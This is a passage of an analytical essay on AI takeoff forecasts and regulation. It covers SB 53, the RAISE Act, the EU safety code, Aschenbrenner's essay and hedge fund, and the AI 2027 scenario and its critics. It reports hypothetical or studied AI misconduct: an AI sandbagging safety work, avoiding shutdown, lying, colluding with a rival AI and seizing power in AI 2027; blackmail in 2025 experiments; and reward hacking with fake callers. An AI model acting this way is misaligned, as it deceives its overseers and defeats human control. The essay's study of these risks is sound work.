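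Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, but deception counts even without an injury if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such behavior does not count in a test designed to provoke it, so developers would not have had to report the shutdown and blackmail experiments of 2025. They also might not have to report a model that escaped without deceiving anyone and had not yet hurt anyone.

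The duty to publish a framework and the fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies, but it also leaves a gap. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company that followed such a plan could train the world's most powerful model with almost no revenue, and would not have to publish a framework.

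### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones, which partly addressed the problem of capable models that were cheap to train.

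Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes her reported threat to veto the bill unless the legislature replaced its text with California's. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

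The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definitions almost word for word and drops the ban. It lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office within its financial regulator that can write further disclosure rules. Large developers must register with the office, but it cannot reject a model. These rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

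### Europe keeps a condition on going ahead

The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks." In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code describing one way to comply. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

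The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The definition does not require that anyone be injured. The chapter lists possible causes including misalignment with human values, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, and models "autonomously creating or improving AI models." Elsewhere it notes that a systemic risk may outpace attempts to contain it and be impossible to reverse. All four parts of the argument for a dangerous takeoff therefore appear in an official European document, which was not true of any of the 2023 texts. The chapter presents them as possibilities that a company must examine, without estimating how likely they are, and cites the precautionary principle for cases where the evidence is incomplete.

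Companies that sign agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, but it must define measurable levels of danger, leave a margin for error and justify its decision to the EU's AI Office. This is the closest remaining equivalent to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, and it also covers development.

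The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply with the Act without following the Code, and that from August 2026 the Commission can demand information and recall models.

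| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (amended) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 | 10^25 operations |
| Loss of control | Criminal conduct with limited oversight | Evading the control of developer or user | Same as SB 53 | Losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model |
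| Limit on dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk | None | None | No development, sale or use unless risk is acceptable |
| Duty to be able to shut down | Yes, before training | None | None | None specified |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

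For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, against $1 million in California.

The American laws do cover AI used inside a company in one respect, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because AI systems would do research on better AI inside a company, possibly long before the public saw those systems. Officials would receive about 12 summaries during a three-year takeoff, the length Davidson forecast, but might receive none during one that lasted ten weeks. Neither law would let officials order the company to stop, even if a summary arrived in time.

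## 2024 to 2026: an essay on superintelligence becomes a hedge fund

In June 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a 22-year-old former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead." It predicted that AI could probably do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade, and it argued that regulation would be too slow to keep up. Within months Aschenbrenner was raising money for a hedge fund called Situational Awareness.

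Aschenbrenner had spent about a year on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI far smarter than people. Goldman (2025) reports in a Fortune profile that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a planning document, and that the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's security inadequate. OpenAI denied this.

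The essay spread quickly among investors and national security officials. In his blog post *Situational Awareness*, Aaronson, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner, called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) found it useful but noted that it relied on "lots of speculation and projection." One AI governance expert told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was packaging them well.

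### Counting orders of magnitude

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together, they increased "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

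He called the third source of progress "unhobbling," meaning removing limits that keep people from using abilities a model already has. Examples are letting a model reason step by step, use other software, or work on a problem for days.

| Source of progress | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, most likely 2 |
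| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, most likely about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another jump of the same size could produce a system as good as an expert. He thought this prediction required only "believing in straight lines on a graph," not any exotic beliefs.

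The straight lines, however, show computing power. Nobody has a unit of ability that would show whether the step from preschooler to high-school student equals the step from there to expert, so the last step is an analogy rather than an extrapolation. Gains from unhobbling are also hard to add to the total. Better training and tools raised the success rate of the same underlying GPT-4 model on one set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, but that increase doesn't convert into a fixed number of orders of magnitude.

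Aschenbrenner took the shortage of training data more seriously than any other obstacle. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public collection of web text held about 30 trillion, not counting duplicates. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. He saw "a very real chance things stall out," but expected laboratories to get around the shortage by having models practice on problems and learn from their mistakes. OpenAI released o1, a model trained in roughly this way, three months after the essay. His forecast that chatbots would turn into agents has also held up well.

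### A hundred million researchers

The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's 1965 argument, which Aschenbrenner tries to quantify. He assumed that companies would have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, each renting for about a dollar an hour. At the prices of the time, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of very roughly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments would leave 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory.

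He claimed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The speedup would be smaller than the increase in effort mainly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automated researchers would have no more of it than people do. But he expected them to choose experiments better, make fewer mistakes and learn more from small tests.

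Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' methods. Academics lacked both computing power and inside knowledge, so both explanations fit.

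*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared algorithmic improvements that work at any scale with others that need a lot of computing power. In experiments on small models, the first kind gave gains equivalent to as much as 3.5 times the computing power, while the second kind made the models worse, though less so as they grew. Researchers who relied on small tests could therefore discard some of the best ideas. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers this one of the main points in dispute about whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name because some of the gains come from better data.

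Aschenbrenner had studied economic growth, and he used a rough calculation to answer the objection that ideas get harder to find. Algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. In the notation of the chip example above, A^β rose tenfold while A rose 100-fold, so β is 0.5. If AI took over the research, and its research effort doubled whenever A doubled, φ would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is the explosive case.

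This calculation attributes all the progress to the staff, but by his own estimate training compute also grew about 100-fold in those years. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, and research effort is the square root of the product of staff and computing power, then effort rose about 32-fold and β is 0.75. If AI multiplies the staff but the number of chips stays fixed, effort grows only as the square root of A, and φ is 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so under this plausible change to the assumptions progress fizzles out instead of exploding.

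Aschenbrenner's second answer depends less on the exponent. Even if the process eventually died out, a millionfold increase in research effort might bring several orders of magnitude of progress first. He also accepted that the last tasks might be hard to automate, and thought this would delay the explosion by a couple of years. In that scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by at least 3 a year later, and by at least 10 in 2028 or 2029.

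He warned of "a real possibility that we will lose control," because the transition would be too fast for people to follow and they would have to trust AI systems during it. This is the old argument about takeoff speed and permanent mistakes, but he proposed different remedies from Yudkowsky's.

### Power plants, chips and the Project

If the trends in computing power continued, someone would have to build an enormous amount of equipment. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives these rough projections:

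| Year | Power for the largest training cluster | Cost of that cluster | Total AI investment in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | Billions of dollars | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion | $8 trillion |

A 100-gigawatt cluster would use more than a fifth of US electricity production, which had grown by only about 5% in a decade. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could supply the extra power, with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, if the government relaxed its permit rules and technology companies gave up some climate commitments. He considered chips a smaller obstacle in the long run. AI used less than 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most such chips, although memory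 and the packaging that connects it to processors were already scarce.

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* raises a problem with these projections. Companies that make turbines, copper wire and electrical equipment would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. Those companies do not expect superintelligence, and many lost money in earlier booms. Someone who believes in a fast takeoff may see good reason to spend trillions within five years, but cannot do so unless these more cautious suppliers build the factories.

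Aschenbrenner wrote that shares of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and TSMC were "still not even close to fully priced in." Analysts had predicted that Nvidia's revenue would reach $120 billion to $130 billion in 2025. He expected more than $200 billion, and Nvidia took in that much in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

The political part of the essay concerns China. *The Free World Must Prevail* predicted that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner forecast that the American government would take charge of building it by 2027 or 2028, with the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command such a weapon. He wrote that safety standards might suit slow progress,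 but that managing an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* suggests that such a project was feasible. It estimates that by the end of 2027 a national effort could carry out a training run otherwise possible only around 2030, for a smaller share of national income than NASA spent each year during the Apollo program. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he did not properly consider a pause and was too pessimistic about international cooperation. His reasoning resembles that of OpenAI's founders, with China in the place of Google, and is open to the same objection. He hoped the winner could "spend some of our lead" on safety, but a rival that feared losing everything would try hard to close that lead.

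Some people in AI safety felt betrayed. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that they thought Aschenbrenner had "sold out" by turning their warnings into a pitch to investors.

### The fund's rise

Aschenbrenner's first backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on AI forecasting, became director of research. According to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a summary of regulatory filings, the main fund took its first money on November 1, 2024, and had raised about $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026.

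Aschenbrenner bought shares in companies that supply what AI developers need. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes large positions in the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, the data-center company CoreWeave, and Bitcoin miners whose sites already had plenty of electricity. The fund also owned shares in the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix and a stake in Anthropic.

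The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and about 200% over the full year. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* reports a further gain of about 270% in the first five months of 2026 and a total gain of more than 1,000% since launch. These figures are consistent, because money that triples and then grows 3.7-fold ends up at about 11 times its starting value.

Reports of the fund's size are harder to compare, because they measure different things.

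| Date | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over $1.5 billion | Assets under management |
| End of 2025 | $5.5 billion | US holdings in a regulatory filing |
| End of March 2026 | $13.68 billion | US holdings in a filing, including options |
| June 2026 | Over $20 billion | Assets under management |
| Peak | $45 billion | "Capital," according to press reports |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | What was left after the losses |

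*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows why the filings are a poor guide to the fund's investments. Of the $13.68 billion reported, $8.46 billion was in put options on chip stocks, which gain value when prices fall. A fund must report an option at the value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option cost. Filings also leave out foreign shares and private companies, so SK Hynix and Anthropic did not appear.

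The $45 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the others. A fund that loses 67% and has $10 billion left must have started with about $30 billion. The reported returns imply a gain of nearly 50% in June, which would also have turned $20 billion into about $30 billion. The higher figure may be a brief peak in July, or it may include borrowed money.

### July 2026

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, recounts how the fund nearly failed in the week of Aschenbrenner's wedding. He had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital on his main bets. In July investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and some memory-chip stocks fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, and the sales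 pushed prices down further.

An investor who has one dollar and borrows three can buy four dollars' worth of shares. If the shares fall 17%, the investor loses 68 cents, about two-thirds of the original dollar. If they fall 30%, the loss is $1.20, which is more than the original dollar. Without borrowing, the same investor would have lost 17% or 30% and could have waited for prices to recover.

Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. On July 30, before the market opened, Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares for more than 10% below their market value. Sen and Saini of Reuters report that Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that day, "We let you down this month." The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, later disclosed a loss on its stake while refinancing its debt, according to Fortune (2026).

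Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% after fees from July to September. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September because of very large gains before July. These figures predate another fall in AI stocks in October.

In November, Klotter (2026) said in *Nicht schon wieder*, a German market report, that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026 and held only nine positions. These figures contradict the investor letter if they refer to the whole fund. They more likely refer to the American shares in the regulatory filings, most of which Citadel had bought.

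The gains are evidence that Aschenbrenner understood earlier than most investors how much companies would spend on chips and electricity, but not of a fast takeoff, because the same shares would have risen if AI had simply been a very profitable product that needed a lot of hardware. In terms of the worked example, the fund could make money at φ = 0.5 as easily as at φ = 1.5. The fund also could not profit from the worst case in his essay, because investors could not collect their returns after humans lost control of a superintelligence.

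The collapse is also a poor test of the fund's opinions about AI, because an investor can be right about where a technology will be in 2030 and still go bankrupt in 2026 by borrowing too much. AI did not stop improving in July 2026, and a fund with the same opinions and no debt would have survived without help.

### Safe Superintelligence and Recursive

Other investors put money directly into companies that hoped to build superintelligence or self-improving AI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with the researcher Daniel Levy and with Gross, who was one of Aschenbrenner's backers. The company had no product when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion in April 2025, at $32 billion. Andreessen Horowitz took part in the first round, although Andreessen had dismissed the danger from superintelligence.

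Recursive, led by the computer scientist Richard Socher, is trying to get AI to do the work of AI researchers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reports that the company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion from investors including Google's venture arm GV, Nvidia and the venture arm of the chipmaker AMD. Investors do not need much faith in an intelligence explosion to accept such a valuation. If success would make a company worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of success is worth $5 billion. Chipmakers have another reason to invest, because a company like Recursive needs chips whether or not it succeeds.

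In December 2026 Socher gave three reasons for thinking self-improving AI is manageable. First, it depends on outside resources. AI needs computing power, just as a factory in which robots build robots would still need supplies. Second, he described self-improvement as a matter of degree. Third, he said his company sets the rewards and the environments in which its AI learns. The point about supplies is a good answer to stories about robot armies but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, whose automated researchers work inside data centers that already exist.

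Socher also trusts the market. He argued that a company that has spent billions on an AI with the wrong goals will turn it off because customers will not pay for it. This should work for faults that customers notice, provided, as Lichtenberg points out, that the AI can still be turned off. It would not work for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to resist. Socher's own example shows that it is hard to set the right reward, because each correction fixes only the fault that someone has noticed. An AI told to raise customer satisfaction scores might create a million fake callers, and if the callers had to be real, it might give each of them a $1,000 gift certificate.

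Socher also argued against a pause, saying that slowing everyone down equally would keep the current leaders in front and that other countries would not slow down until they were ahead. These may be good reasons to oppose a pause, but they have no bearing on whether self-improving AI is safe. He did, however, call AI that gets steadily better at hacking "a major issue."

### The interest-rate test

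Aschenbrenner's fund reflected the opinions of a few people. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to find out what financial markets as a whole expect. They argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction. Situational Awareness cites their work in a footnote.

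People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders must offer more to attract savings. The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 31%. Share prices are a less reliable guide, because growth raises profits but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and extinction makes them worth nothing.

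Investors who are uncertain about explosive growth or extinction can use a simple calculation to estimate how much a given probability of either should move interest rates. It assumes that a bond's repayment is worth almost nothing to its owner after either event. If the probability of either event before the bond matures in T years is p, the yield must rise by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
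|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the yield on 10-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about 1.5% to 1.9%, and the 30-year yield rose from about 1.6% to 2.6%. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the 10-year rise would imply only about a 4% chance of an explosion or extinction within ten years, and the 30-year rise about a 26% chance within thirty. If investors gave even odds to Aschenbrenner's timetable, the 10-year yield would be much higher. But the table shows that the test can't rule out a one-in-ten chance over 30 years, because that would raise yields by only about 0.4 points, and ordinary changes in government borrowing can easily do the same.

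Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data from many countries showing that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. Earlier studies had found only a weak connection. Some evidence about mortality comes from Malawi, where people saved more after AIDS treatment became available nearby and they could expect to live longer. None of this evidence involves growth of 30% a year or human extinction, so the test applies the theory far outside the range economists have checked.

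People might also respond to AI by saving more. Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that "capital will really matter" in the decade after AGI. A worker who expects machines to take over most jobs may want to own as much as possible before then, and that saving would hold interest rates down. But companies that borrow to build data centers push rates up, even if their managers expect only a profitable business.

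In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at shorter periods and found that long-term US yields usually fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. On the standard theory, this means that after the releases investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The sample is small, though, and other news arrived in the same weeks.

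Markets can also be wrong, as they were about Nvidia's revenue. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who is sure the market is wrong can profit by borrowing at today's long-term rates, and spend the money now even if the world is about to end. The bet works best with a loan that the lender cannot call in early, such as a fixed-rate mortgage. Aschenbrenner's banks, however, could demand more collateral whenever his shares fell.

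## 2025: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Two long texts published in April 2025 shaped much of the debate that followed. "AI 2027" is a month-by-month story in which an intelligence explosion begins in early 2027. In "AI as Normal Technology," the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades.

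Daniel Kokotajlo led the team behind AI 2027. He had worked on governance at OpenAI and, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Scott Alexander, who had questioned OpenAI's openness in 2015, rewrote the text in a livelier style. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the team a venture investor whose firm had invested early in Anthropic. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

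The title of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* misled some readers. In a note added later, the team explains that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as capable as people. Their median dates, with even odds of an earlier or later arrival, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians were later because each forecast gave some probability to much later dates.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

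In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland (2025) assume that a company has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this coder as it has researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They then ask how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence if training compute did not grow.

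For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Research speed-up | Human-only time to next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
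| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | n/a | April 2028 |

People working alone would need 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 years. If the speed-up rises smoothly from each value in the table to the next, the three steps take about five, four and two months. The full simulation gives a median of about a year, because it allows for much longer steps.

The figure of 5 comes from an argument about bottlenecks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If nothing else changed, research would go five times faster only if coding had taken up about 81% of the time. They think abundant coding labor would also let a company organize its research better. The figure of 25 rests mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

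The higher speed-ups matter more to the result and have less evidence behind them. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limited the speed-up to 25-fold, the same 118 years of work would take about five years instead of one. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* considers what a 2,500-fold speed-up would involve. An AI might choose experiments ten times as well and learn five times as much from each. Together these would give a 50-fold speed-up, so another factor of 50 would have to come from fewer bugs, cheaper experiments and similar improvements.

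Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They estimate that people alone would take between 2.4 years and a million years to complete the last step. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

### A committee votes six to four

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain trained it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-4 ends up with a mix of aims, such as doing more research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and cares about people about as much as most people care about insects.

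In AI 2027, training rewards habits that help with almost any task, and those habits become the AI's goals. This is closer to how companies build AI now than the scenario Bostrom worried about, in which someone installs a simple goal such as calculating pi. However, AI 2027 says that researchers have no consensus on which goals would result from training.

OpenBrain's safety researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been holding back. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

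In the "race" ending they vote 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes the government's most trusted adviser and makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI. The two countries adopt a shared AI that both believe is safe. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, this AI waits until robots run the economy, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question copies of Agent-4 separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They replace it with a weaker model that reasons in readable English. The government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computers, which raises the company's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence still arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. It obeys a small group of executives and officials,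 and the story ends with a world government under American control.

The AI Futures Project does not recommend the second ending, which it wrote to show how people might plausibly stay in charge. The ending is also optimistic, because the researchers get from a scheming model to a trustworthy one in about three months. They can do this because they can read the model's reasoning. The team says misaligned goals would be much easier to notice if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest English when they took over research.

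### A curve that always reaches infinity

The assumption that a superhuman coder could exist by 2027 needed its own forecast, which drew the most detailed technical criticism. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published that criticism in June 2025 as *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One version of the forecast extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR rates a model by its "time horizon," the length of the tasks, timed by how long they take people, that it completes with a given success rate. At 80% success, the forecast started from 15 minutes in 2025. In one of its main cases, the horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The doubling times then add up to

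4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

by which point the horizon is infinite. In the notation of the worked example near the start, this is φ of about 1.15.

As titotal pointed out, the curve gives an answer of 45 months whatever time horizon it starts from. When a reader changed the starting point in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had given this curve a probability of about 40% and had not varied the 10% figure it depends on.

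The forecast had other faults. A second version described fitting a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model. The model also implied that AI was already speeding up research far more than one of the forecasters believed. titotal then drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

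The team paid titotal and another critic $500 each. Their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, came out late that year and admitted several errors. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team said that the alternative to a flawed model was "vibes," and they stood by the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit to its time horizon, and that it can reach that point only if the doublings speed up.

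The argument about unlimited horizons is reasonable, but it doesn't imply a date, because the horizon could double at a steady pace for ten years before the doubling sped up. titotal's criticism therefore seriously weakens the claim that the model supported 2027 in particular, but does much less to weaken the claim that 2027 was possible. It doesn't apply to the takeoff forecast, which starts from the assumption that a superhuman coder exists.

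The team has since moved its dates both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines again.

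### How the dated predictions compare with events

AI 2027 contains more predictions that critics can check than most forecasts of an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
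| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

METR's measurements kept up with a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but they rose at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph. Other forecasters also overestimated scores on the software test and, in a survey, underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

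In the AI 2027 scenario, by the end of 2026 the leading company has annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes research on algorithms about 1.9 times as fast. In a 2026 exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast and that valuation was about on track. The research speed-up is the most important of these figures for a takeoff and the hardest to measure. METR found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools, while Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if coding speed did double, research would speed up by much less.

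Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI would scare people with its hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism, and in 2026 it did. As of December 2026, the most important prediction is not yet due, because the scenario dates its superhuman coder to March 2027. The record so far supports the team's judgment of near-term trends but provides little evidence about the intelligence explosion.

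### Methods, applications and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about AI's speed treat several processes as one. Researchers invent methods, such as a new way to train language models. Companies then build applications with those methods. People and organizations change how they work to use the applications, a process economists call diffusion. A method can improve in months, while diffusion takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years.

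Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They conclude that high test scores are weak evidence of usefulness, since a lawyer's work, for example, is different from answering bar exam questions.

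*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts limits on how fast applications can improve. Self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, a few at a time, because nobody would accept the accidents that faster learning would cause. Much knowledge inside organizations is not written down, and some questions require slow experiments on people. These limits resemble the economists' weak links. Like Brooks's point about slow adoption, they apply less to a loop that runs inside one company, as in *AI 2027*.

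Evidence since 2025 is mixed. Official productivity figures still show no clear transformation, and no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals. But coding agents spread very quickly through software companies, although Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed how few working hours people spent with AI. Revenue grew faster than even the *AI 2027* team expected. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would far surpass people at many mental tasks, as it has at chess, but mathematics now looks like one of those tasks. Their more specific predictions were that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. These are better tests of the danger they had in mind.

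### Control without equal intelligence

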